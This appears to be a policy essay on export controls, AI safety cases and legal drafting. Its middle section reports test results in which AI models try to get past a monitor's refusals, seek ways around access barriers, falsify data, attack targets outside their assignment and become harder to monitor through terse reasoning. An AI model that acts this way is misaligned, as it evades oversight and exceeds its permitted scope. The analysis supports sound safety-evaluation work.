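In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened a different chip control but kept the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. Trump had said the previous month that H200 sales would support American jobs and manufacturing while protecting national security.

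Pillsbury's *Trump Advanced AI Semiconductors Actions* describes several conditions for exporters. A qualified US laboratory that isn't controlled by companies from China or the other listed countries has to test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The application also has to cover the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, which are meant to prevent unauthorised remote access.

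The January amendment let more chips into China and also created security duties, because BIS could now allow, on conditions, exports it would normally have refused. Withdrawing the Diffusion rule removed both the licence and the conditions. The amendment may not have made anyone safer, because guards and customer checks can keep outsiders away from the chips but do little about a buyer that intends to misuse them.

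### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent time on them abroad. This was possible because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap by controlling the chips in the data centre.

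An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H100s to Chinese customers would therefore exceed the threshold, although neither would alone.

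Several duties now depend on this licence requirement:

- Exporters, foreign chip foundries and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers.
- An operator that starts serving such customers above the threshold must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.
- Operators that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

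The first two duties are already in force, but the deadline for existing operators has not arrived. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it can also attach conditions to individual licences. The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies do not need a licence if the exporter files reports.

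BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip shipments. It argued that the computing power could train models that support weapons development and cyber-espionage. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A customer could rent 800 H100s for recommendations and later switch to training a language model. The licence requirement would then apply, but the operator would have to find out about the switch.

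The rule's wording also depends on another executive order. BIS calls AI "Super Intelligence" because Trump's Executive Order 14434 replaced the term. Revoking that order would probably not affect the licence requirement, which identifies chips by their export classification numbers.

In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed the classification for model weights and several licence exceptions, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on foreign-made chips that rely on US technology. The 2025 announcement had left companies unsure which parts of the rule still applied, but to rescind it formally, the drafters had to specify which text to delete and therefore decide what to keep.

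## Safety cases whose claims rest on the same evidence

A developer can lose the basis for a safety decision when several parts of a safety argument rely on one assumption that has become less believable. This can happen even if nobody revokes an order or edits a definition. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and reported that this reasoning had become less informative.

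### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases first became a formal practice in the United Kingdom. They later spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective must be an outcome, such as the system being safe enough. Running the best available tests doesn't qualify, because a developer could do that and still release a dangerous system. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, so a case for a chatbot doesn't automatically cover the same model running unattended on a company's servers.

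A developer can build the argument in four steps:

1. State the top claim, including its scope.
2. Break it into sub-claims that would together establish it.
3. Attach evidence to each sub-claim.
4. Write down the assumptions that must hold for the evidence to support the sub-claim.

Engineers often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming such arguments. Here is a simplified version for an invented coding agent:

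```
TOP CLAIM: The agent is safe enough for staff to use on company code
|
+-- Claim 1: It rarely attempts harmful actions
|     Evidence: it behaved well in 1,000 test tasks
|     Assumption R: its written reasoning shows why it acts
|
+-- Claim 2: A monitor stops most harmful attempts
|     Evidence: the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attempts
|     Assumption R: its written reasoning shows why it acts
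|
+-- Claim 3: It can't reach customer data
      Evidence: hired hackers failed to get through
      Assumption N: the network hasn't changed since the test
```

Claim 2 needs assumption R because the monitor reads the agent's reasoning for signs of trouble. Claim 1 also needs it, though less obviously, since the testers read the reasoning to check whether the agent behaved well only because it recognized a test.

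Suppose the developer then trains the agent to reason more briefly, to save money, and the agent stops writing down much of what leads to its actions. The wording of Claims 1 and 2 stays the same, and the test results are still accurate for the earlier agent. But those results now give much less support to claims about the current agent. Claim 3 is unaffected. The agent may be as well behaved as before, but the developer has less reason to believe it. Someone who noticed only that the monitor had got worse would miss that the evidence for a second layer of protection had also weakened.

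### OpenAI's evidence that Astra is aligned

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the material for a safety case, though it doesn't follow the format of one. Its safeguards section summarizes an internal report that OpenAI's leaders relied on when they decided the safeguards were sufficient. The report covers malicious use of Astra for cyberattacks and unauthorized harmful actions by Astra itself. The written reasoning matters mostly for the second danger.

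OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists five possible claims about misalignment. One is that the model lacks autonomy, which OpenAI could hardly claim for a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. Two claims about alignment are that the model applies human values in new situations and that it follows instructions even when they are vague. The other two are that people and AI systems oversee the model effectively, and that its access is too limited for it to do serious harm.

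Some of the alignment evidence comes from what Astra did in tests. In one test, a second model refused to let the tested model run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the models met barriers such as access-denied errors. Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained Astra to pass them.

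Other evidence relies more on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and judged misalignment by reading the chain of thought. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. Fewer flags could mean that Astra behaved better or that it wrote down less for the monitor to find. Better behavior probably explains most of the difference, because serious flags tend to involve visible actions, such as deleting data without approval.

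OpenAI also checked whether Astra was behaving well because it suspected a test. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown it, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but OpenAI could exclude only tasks where a model had written down its suspicion, so the check relies on the same assumption as the result it was meant to confirm.

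Apollo Research, an outside tester, had the same difficulty. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

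The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, got less favorable results. In simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and UK AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its behavior.

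### How monitorability fell

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI measured it by giving Astra a task and asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

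When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Astra also generally scored lower when the monitor saw everything. OpenAI attributed most of the drop to shorter, less informative reasoning, which was sometimes nearly empty. But Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only its actions and outputs. OpenAI attributed this partly to final answers that included more about what had influenced them and partly to quirks in the tests.

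UK AISI found that Astra could do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, rated by how long they take people, Astra could solve problems of about 31 minutes half the time, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. Astra was also generally better than Sol at avoiding detection in tests that instructed the models to do so.

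The trend extends beyond OpenAI. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that post, that some had weakened faster than they expected. Developers typically use one AI model to monitor another's actions and reasoning, so many of them probably rely on the same assumption as OpenAI.

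A model's reasoning also has uses beyond monitoring. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from May, treats three activities as parts of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A model whose reasoning reveals less is likely to be harder to oversee at all three stages.

### Which of Astra's safeguards share the reliance

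| Safeguard | What it works from | Does it rely on Astra's written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, tested by actions | What Astra did in staged tasks | Partly, to judge whether Astra suspected a test |
| Alignment, tested by replaying staff tasks | Flags based on the chain of thought | Yes |
| Misalignment monitoring | Reasoning and actions in real time | Partly, since a monitor can still see harmful actions |
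| Isolation and restricted access | The design of OpenAI's systems | No |
| Refusals and misuse classifiers | Mainly users' requests and Astra's replies | Very little |
| Limits on who gets advanced cyber abilities | Who the user is | No |

The last two safeguards deal mainly with malicious users and do little about a model that acts on its own. Isolation is the main protection against that danger among those in the table that don't rely on written reasoning. It works best inside OpenAI, and a customer who gives Astra access to a live network removes much of that protection.

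Models may also be able to break through isolation. In a test of software components modeled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol into one. OpenAI said its security doesn't depend on these components, because other barriers surround them. But greater hacking ability could weaken several barriers at once, just as less informative reasoning weakens several kinds of evidence.

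OpenAI replies in the system card that the model's underlying alignment is "the main lever" for avoiding harm and that "there is no substitute for this". Monitoring shows OpenAI what its models do and adds a second layer of protection. OpenAI was confident in releasing Astra despite the fall in monitorability because Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did.

This answers the worry that the monitor might miss something, because a well-aligned model gives it little to catch. It answers the worry about evidence less well, because OpenAI also uses the model's reasoning to judge how well aligned it is. The action-based tests support OpenAI's position considerably, since a model that never tries to get around a refusal passes regardless of what it wrote beforehand. But they cover a narrow set of situations, and OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in them doesn't establish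 that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, suggests that some of Astra's better-aligned behavior may be a warning sign.

OpenAI also promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The card doesn't give the limit. Without a number or a named test, outsiders can't tell whether a later model has crossed it.

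New sources of evidence would help more than more tests of the same kind. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In November it also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. It is valuable that these assessors don't share OpenAI's commercial interests, but if they also judge alignment by reading the chain of thought, their conclusions will share the weaknesses of that evidence.

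### What a shared cause does to layered protection

Suppose a developer has three layers of protection, and each fails one time in ten when a model attempts something harmful. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts.

Now suppose a fifth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause that defeats all three layers at once. The shared cause occurs in 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of attempts, or 2%. In the other 98%, each layer must still fail about 8.2% of the time for its overall rate to stay at one in ten, and all three then fail together only about 0.05% of the time. The total is:

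0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

So all three layers fail in about 2% of attempts, roughly twenty times as often as the independent calculation suggests, although no single layer has become less reliable. The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth making:

| Protection | All layers fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers, a fifth of failures shared | About 2% |
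| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same shared cause | About 2% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer without it | About 0.2% |

These numbers are illustrative, and none comes from tests of Astra. The calculation also assumes the shared cause defeats every layer completely, whereas less informative reasoning only makes Astra's monitor less likely to notice a problem. A realistic estimate would require data on how often the alignment tests and the monitor miss the same behavior. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring ways to estimate the remaining risk based on how controls work together as well as individually.

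The calculation takes the one-in-ten figures as known, but a developer has to estimate them. If the estimates for two layers rely on the same flawed assumption, both are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and the developer will think it has more protection than it does.

### Conclusions that later models inherit

A safety argument can also rely on a finding about a different model. The Preparedness Framework states in a footnote that when OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has judged to be below High, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Distilling means training one model, usually smaller, on another's outputs, and quantizing means storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory.

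The framework also lets OpenAI reuse safeguards, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. This is sensible because a compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too, and testing every variant from scratch would take time away from testing new frontier models.

But a mistake about the original model passes to every model that inherits its rating, as it does with reference models under the EU's Code of Practice. If better tests showed that the original had been High, its distilled copies might be High too. Taken literally, the footnote's exception doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when capability has increased, and the copies may be no more capable than the original. The word "ordinarily" allows OpenAI to reassess them, but the footnote doesn't require it to. The Code at least sets a deadline for replacing a failed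 reference model.

Tests sometimes turn out to be flawed. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of the three tests it had used to check whether models were reaching Critical in biology. In one, the number of correct answers was supposed to be secret, but some versions of the model worked it out from a label containing "single_true". That flaw would tend to raise scores, so it doesn't cast much doubt on earlier findings that models fell short of Critical. The other test, on designing DNA sequences, scored models against a computer program's predictions without establishing that the designs would work in a laboratory. A low score on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and OpenAI had used the test to help assess earlier models.

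A safety argument can also stop applying when the model stays the same but its use changes. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The framework requires a new assessment if a change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI makes that judgement itself, so the protection depends on someone noticing which parts of the old argument assumed shorter or more closely supervised work.

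### Keeping a safety case up to date

Safety engineers worked on this problem long before AI companies adopted safety cases. Tim Kelly and John McDermid, of the University of York, described a method in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001). Applied to the invented coding agent, it has five steps:

1. Recognize a challenge to the safety case. The agent now writes down less of its reasoning.
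2. Find the element of the diagram that the challenge affects, which is assumption R.
3. Follow the links from that element to everything it supports. They lead to claims 1 and 2, and through them to the top claim.
4. Decide how to respond. The developer could gather new evidence, narrow a claim, add a safeguard or withdraw the agent.
5. Repair the argument, and check whether the repair has affected anything else.

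The third step shows only which claims might be affected, so an engineer still has to judge how much each one has weakened. The method also works only if somebody listed the assumption under every claim that depends on it. If the diagram had listed R under claim 2 but not claim 1, the developer would have repaired the monitor and kept trusting the alignment tests.

OpenAI made a small fix of this kind to the Astra card on 9 September, six days after the release. It expanded the limitations in the alignment section and told readers to consider Astra's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring when interpreting the results. The test results did not change, but OpenAI now stated more clearly how strong a conclusion they could support.

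AI models change much faster than aircraft or power stations, so recent work tries to automate part of the process. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, borrows methods from the self-driving car industry. A developer links claims to measurements called safety performance indicators and revises the case as the measurements change. For the coding agent, one indicator might be the share of staged attempts that the monitor catches. If the minimum were 90% and the share fell to 80%, the system would flag the claims that depend on it. Automation is less useful for assumptions that are hard to measure, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

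OpenAI takes a step in the same direction in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it promises to record the conditions under which its reason for accepting a risk may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must also reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes a model's abilities, a riskier use and a serious incident.

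OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe under the EU's Code. Under the first exception, OpenAI could miss a problem with the evidence. If researchers showed that a test used for Astra was unreliable, Astra's capabilities would not have changed. The duty to respond when the basis has been undermined should cover that discovery, but only if someone connects the faulty test to the claims that relied on it.

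The recorded conditions could provide that connection, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish them and doesn't specify who checks them or how often. A vague entry, such as "monitoring becomes less effective", would be easy to overlook or argue about. For Astra, a useful entry would set a minimum monitorability score and state that both the monitor and the alignment tests depend on it.

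## What legal drafting offers for finding broken dependencies

Public reviews of safety frameworks mostly grade what each company has promised. Six researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for the December 2025 paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

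The scores are low partly because the researchers took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. The researchers also published quotes and reasons for each score, so a company can see which promises it lacks. It is much less clear whether this kind of review can show when a promise has stopped working because something else changed.

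### What grading by criterion can detect

Suppose a framework scores 90% for its promise to halt development and 0% for defining the danger level that triggers the halt. With equal weights, it averages 45%. But the company is never clearly obliged to halt, because nobody can tell when a model has reached that level. Averaging lets a high score on one part offset a zero on another, even though a conditional duty needs every part.

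The SaferAI researchers partly address this by looking for pairs of risk and safeguard indicators, and for a reason to think the safeguard is enough at that level of risk. Their method covers the link between a trigger and its safeguard, but not a link to a definition on another page or in a statute.

They got closer by comparing successive versions of two frameworks. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds covered AI that speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version referred only to "historical rates". The researchers lowered Google's scores for defining thresholds and risk tolerance. They list no matching change in the scores for the safeguards that the threshold triggers, although a vaguer threshold makes it harder to show that any safeguard is due.

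The method works better when the weakness is in the clause itself. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, and its scores fell on the criteria those commitments addressed.

The researchers also noticed some dependencies just by reading closely. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a rival's release could put a Meta model below the threshold. The researchers warn that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

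The graders assessed only one document per company, so they could not have scored links between documents. For Anthropic, they chose version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy over the newer Frontier Compliance Framework because the policy was more comprehensive. That choice is sensible for comparing companies, but the compliance framework is the document that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow.

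### Five drafting tools

People who draft statutes routinely have to look for these links. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for the US House of Representatives, includes among its key questions whether existing law must be amended to avoid conflicts with the new policy. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015) has separate guidelines on references, amending acts and repeals.

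The invented company introduced earlier illustrates the main tools. It promises safeguard S for high-risk models on page 3, and it has just narrowed the definition of "high-risk" on page 9.

| Tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming amendment | "Every high-risk model gets safeguard S." | "Every model that gives a beginner useful help gets safeguard S." |
| Table of defined terms | "An outside reviewer examines every high-risk model." | "An outside reviewer examines every model that gives a beginner useful help." |
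| Static reference | "This policy covers frontier models as California law defines them." | "This policy covers frontier models as California law defined them on 1 January 2026." |
| Savings clause | "Version 3 replaces version 2." | "Version 3 replaces version 2, but models released under version 2 keep the safeguards it required." |
| Severability clause | "Sections 4 to 9 operate as a single program." | "If any of sections 4 to 9 ceases to apply, the others stay in force." |

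A conforming amendment changes one provision so that it still works after another has changed. Here the drafter rewrites page 3 so that the safeguard still covers what it did before. The drafter could instead deliberately leave page 3 unchanged and let the safeguard cover less.

A table of defined terms lists where the policy defines each term and everywhere the term appears. For "high-risk", it might show that page 5 also uses the term to decide which models an outside reviewer examines. The drafter could easily have forgotten that use while remembering the one on page 3. If Anthropic had kept such a table, the entry for "highly capable" would have listed external review and the two commitments to delay development.

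The House Office of the Legislative Counsel treats "means" as introducing a closed list and "includes" as introducing an open one, so replacing "includes" with "means" in a definition can narrow every clause that uses the term. It also warns that text inserted into an existing statute takes on that statute's definitions. A company that copies a clause from its voluntary policy into its compliance framework could therefore change what the clause requires without changing its wording.

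References to outside law can be static, which fixes the text as it stood on one date, or dynamic, which follows later amendments. If a reference doesn't specify which, the default can be hard to guess. The US Supreme Court said in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that a reference to a specific section normally freezes the text, while a reference to a general body of law follows later changes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes its scope from the California and EU acts, so a static reference would keep that scope from shrinking if either legislature narrowed its definition, but would miss models that a broader definition added. A company could avoid both problems by keeping the dated definition as a minimum and adding any models that later amendments bring in.

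A savings clause preserves duties or rights that arose under the old text. Under a general US statute, repealing a law doesn't cancel penalties people have already incurred unless Congress expressly says so. Company policies have no such default, so the company has to write its own clause. A similar sentence in the May 2025 chip announcement could have preserved the older China licence requirement.

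Severability clauses keep the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down one part. The Alabama Legislature's *Drafting Style Manual* covers them in a separate rule from savings and repeal clauses. Severability clauses are less useful when a remaining duty depends on the missing part. If a company promises to pause when a model passes benchmark B and then retires benchmark B, a severability clause keeps the promise in force but doesn't supply a new trigger for the pause. The promise needs a fallback, such as treating the model as having passed until the company chooses a replacement test.

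All five tools require someone to find the dependency first. A US House bill published on govinfo would require every amendment to set out the whole section being amended, with insertions and omissions marked. Readers would still have to find the other sections that relied on the old wording, as they do with Anthropic's redlines.

### Health subsidies and the words "established by the State"

The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, set up marketplaces called exchanges where people could buy insurance. Each state could create its own exchange. If a state declined, one section required the federal government to establish "such Exchange" for it. A separate section provided tax credits to make insurance affordable for people on lower incomes, and these covered plans bought through "an Exchange established by the State".

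By 2015, 34 states had left the federal government to set up their insurance exchanges. The tax authority gave credits to buyers in every state, and four Virginia residents challenged this in *King v. Burwell*. They argued that a federal exchange is not "established by the State". If they were right, people in most of the country would lose their subsidies because of an administrative choice their state had made.

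The Supreme Court ruled against them 6 to 3. Chief Justice Roberts agreed that theirs was the most natural reading of the phrase alone, but found the phrase ambiguous in the context of the whole act. Insurers had to accept sick customers, and the credits helped bring enough healthy people into the market to pay for them. Without the credits, the federal exchanges would probably have fallen into a spiral of rising premiums and falling enrollment. Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that the words were plain and that the Court was rewriting them.

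A drafter could have found the problem by listing each clause that depended on who had set up an exchange, and asking what it would do in a state with a federal one:

| Clause | Literal result on a federal exchange |
|---|---|
| Tax credits for plans bought through an exchange "established by the State" | No buyer gets a credit |
| A "qualified individual" lives in the state "that established the Exchange" | The exchange has no qualified customers |
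| Every exchange must give the public information about tax credits | The exchange advertises credits that nobody there can get |

The second row is particularly hard to explain as a deliberate choice, because it would leave an exchange with nobody to serve. Changing the phrase to "an Exchange established by the State, or by the Secretary for the State" would have been a short repair.

The table would not have proved that Congress wanted this repair. The challengers argued that Congress had limited the credits to pressure states into creating exchanges. Scalia pointed out that when Congress wanted a US territory's exchange to count as a state's, it said so. A drafter would have had to ask the legislators what they intended, which is easy before a vote and very hard afterwards.

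### A health insurance penalty set to zero

The same act required most people to have health insurance or pay a penalty. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld this requirement as a tax, partly because the penalty raised revenue. In 2017 Congress eliminated the penalty from 2019 onwards by replacing "$695" with "$0" and reducing the income-based alternative to zero, but it left the sentence requiring insurance unchanged.

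Texas, 17 other states and two individuals then argued that the requirement had lost its constitutional basis, because a penalty that raises no money can't be a tax. They also argued that the requirement was so central to the act that the rest had to be struck down too, including the protections for people with existing illnesses. A district court agreed with both arguments. An appeals court agreed that the requirement was unconstitutional but asked for a closer look at what else should be struck down.

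In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the case by 7 to 2 because the challengers had no right to sue. Nobody could enforce the requirement any more, so they could not show that it had injured them. The act survived without a ruling on either point, including whether its parts could stand separately.

A drafter who traced what relied on the penalty in 2017 would have found at least three things: enforcement of the requirement, the reasoning of the 2012 decision, and congressional findings that the requirement was essential to the insurance market. Congress left those findings in place, and the challengers used them to argue that the act couldn't work without the requirement. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel considers findings generally unnecessary.

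The obvious repairs were to repeal the requirement, update the findings or add a severability clause, which the act lacked. Congress may not have been able to make any of them in 2017, because it passed that year's change under a special Senate procedure that excludes provisions without a budgetary effect, such as a severability clause. If so, legislators would have learned about the risk of the lawsuit from a drafter's check but could not have prevented it in that bill.

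Both cases took years, but they ended with a binding answer, at least on whether people kept their insurance. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2022) describes how agencies interpret a US law after it is enacted and how litigants can challenge those interpretations. A voluntary company policy has no equivalent process. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about misalignment safeguards, OpenAI itself interpreted the policy, in the system card for the model in dispute.

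The lack of official consolidated texts is a smaller gap. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel maintains compilations of many statutes with their amendments worked in, because nobody updates the original printed laws. Companies usually publish each version of a policy as a complete document, which is easier to read. But nobody consolidates a policy with the system cards and blog posts where the company explains how it interprets the policy. A company could do this by publishing a list of dated interpretations, each attached to the clauses it affects.

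### Why removing one duty can mean giving up another

Carlos Alchourrón, a legal philosopher, and David Makinson, a logician, studied repeal as a problem in logic in *Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic* (1981). They started from the fact that a duty can follow from several rules together, so deleting the sentence that states it may not be enough to end it. Suppose a company has three rules:

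1. Every High model needs a safeguards report.
2. If a model needs a safeguards report, work on it pauses until leaders approve the report.
3. Work on every High model pauses until leaders approve its safeguards report.

The company no longer wants to pause work on High models, so it deletes rule 3. Rules 1 and 2 together still require the pause, so the company must also delete one of them, and each choice has a different side effect. Without rule 1, it no longer has to write reports on High models. Without rule 2, it must still write the reports, but work can also continue on any other model that needs one.

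Logic is enough to identify the two options but not to choose between them. Alchourrón and Makinson proposed ranking the rules in advance, so that lower-ranked rules are given up first. Legal systems already rank some rules, such as a constitution above a statute, but two rules can have the same rank, which leaves the choice open. Companies rarely rank the clauses of a safety policy. They could state, for instance, that a reporting rule is given up before a rule that limits what a dangerous model may do.

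The same example also shows how silent disabling works. Suppose the policy never contained rule 3, and the company deletes rule 1 because it finds the reports too burdensome. Work on High models no longer has to pause, even though the wording of rule 2, the only rule that mentions a pause, hasn't changed.

This analysis needs rules with definite consequences. It works for "needs a report" but much less well for "appropriate mitigations", because two people could agree on all the rules and still disagree about what follows from them.

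### Searching a body of law for warning signs

Programmers call a visible feature of a program, such as repeated code, a "code smell" if it is often a sign of a deeper problem. *Law Smells* (Coupette, Hartung and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to the United States Code, the compilation of general and permanent federal laws, using yearly versions from 1998 to 2019.

Their closest measure of a dependency is the reference tree, which contains every provision a reader reaches by following the cross-references from one section, then the references in those provisions, and so on. A large tree makes a section hard to read and raises the risk that an edit deep in the tree will change what the section requires. One section on buying ships in wartime leads through seven titles, or subject volumes, of the Code within two steps. In most titles, the trees had grown by 2019, even after the researchers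 excluded references to very long provisions.

In 2020, Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues mapped the cross-references in US and German federal statutes over about 25 years. They found that both bodies of law had grown substantially in size and complexity, and attributed most of the growth to the expansion of the welfare state. Such a map can show which provisions many others cite, and so where an edit needs the most care. But a citation doesn't show whether the citing provision depends on the other or only mentions it.

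Coupette and colleagues also searched for ambiguous wording by looking for passages with "and" and "or" close together. They judged the grouping grammatically unclear in only 38 of 100 sampled passages, so a person still has to read each result. This search would not have caught the ambiguity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which came from the relationship between two columns of a table.

Outdated names were easier to find. The Senate renamed its Committee on Governmental Affairs in 2005, but at least ten passages in one title of the Code still used the old name in 2019. Readers can work out which committee Congress meant, but a company policy that names a retired test is a more serious problem because the new test may not measure the same ability. When OpenAI retired two of its tests for Critical biological capability, a plain text search could have found every document that still relied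 on them.

Safety frameworks are short enough to check by hand and contain few formal cross-references. Their links run mostly through shared terms, such as "highly capable", or through facts outside the document. A reference tree built only from phrases such as "see section 4" would therefore leave out most links, and its small size could give false reassurance. It would also fail to detect references to the wrong provision. For example, a recital in the EU's Digital Omnibus apparently cites the wrong article, but it would pass an automatic check because the cited article exists.

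### Writing rules as code

Catala is a programming language for statutes that compute a result, such as a tax bill or a benefit payment. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a lawyer and a programmer working through a statute together and placing each piece of code beside the paragraph it represents. The language follows the way drafters usually write, with a general rule first and exceptions later.

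The main example in the Catala paper is a US tax rule on profits from selling a home. One paragraph exempts the profit, the next caps the exemption at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a later one removes the exemption if the owner used it for another sale in the previous two years. Someone who stopped after the first paragraph would get the wrong answer for many taxpayers. Catala requires the programmer to attach each exception to the rule it changes, which makes the dependency explicit.

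Merigoux and colleagues used the language to recode French family benefits and compared the result with the code behind an official online calculator. The calculator's programmers had missed a clear exception in article L755-12 of the social security code, which exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap. They fixed the error after the researchers reported it.

Translating law into code can also expose gaps in it. US law gives a surviving spouse a higher tax exemption on a home sold within two years of their partner's death, but if the partner died on 29 February, there is no 29 February two years later. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, found that one common software tool would move the deadline to 28 February and another to 1 March. They also found several date ambiguities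 in the Catala version of French housing benefits. Anthropic's risk reports could raise the same question, since six months after 31 August would be 31 February. A day's difference would hardly matter there, but the policy doesn't need to leave the date ambiguous.

Conflicts between exceptions are more serious. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of a 20% income tax with two exceptions: 10% for households earning up to $10,000 and 15% for those with at least three children. A household with four children and an income of $9,000 qualifies for both, and the law doesn't specify which rate applies. The paper's tool searches for such cases automatically and produces a concrete example for lawyers to consider. When the researchers planted 20 errors in the housing benefits code, the tool found all 20, in about half a second each on average. They had to plant errors because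 the existing code was too mature to contain many, so the test shows that the tool can find known kinds of error but doesn't measure how often they occur in real drafts.

A safety policy could contain a similar conflict. If one clause stops all training at the Critical level and another requires safety training at every level, the company cannot follow both once it has a Critical model. It would do better to discover this before then.

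The work takes a reasonable amount of time. Merigoux (2022) reported that coding the 106 pages of French housing benefits law took 1.5 to 2 person-months. At that rate, a 30-page policy would take one person about two weeks.

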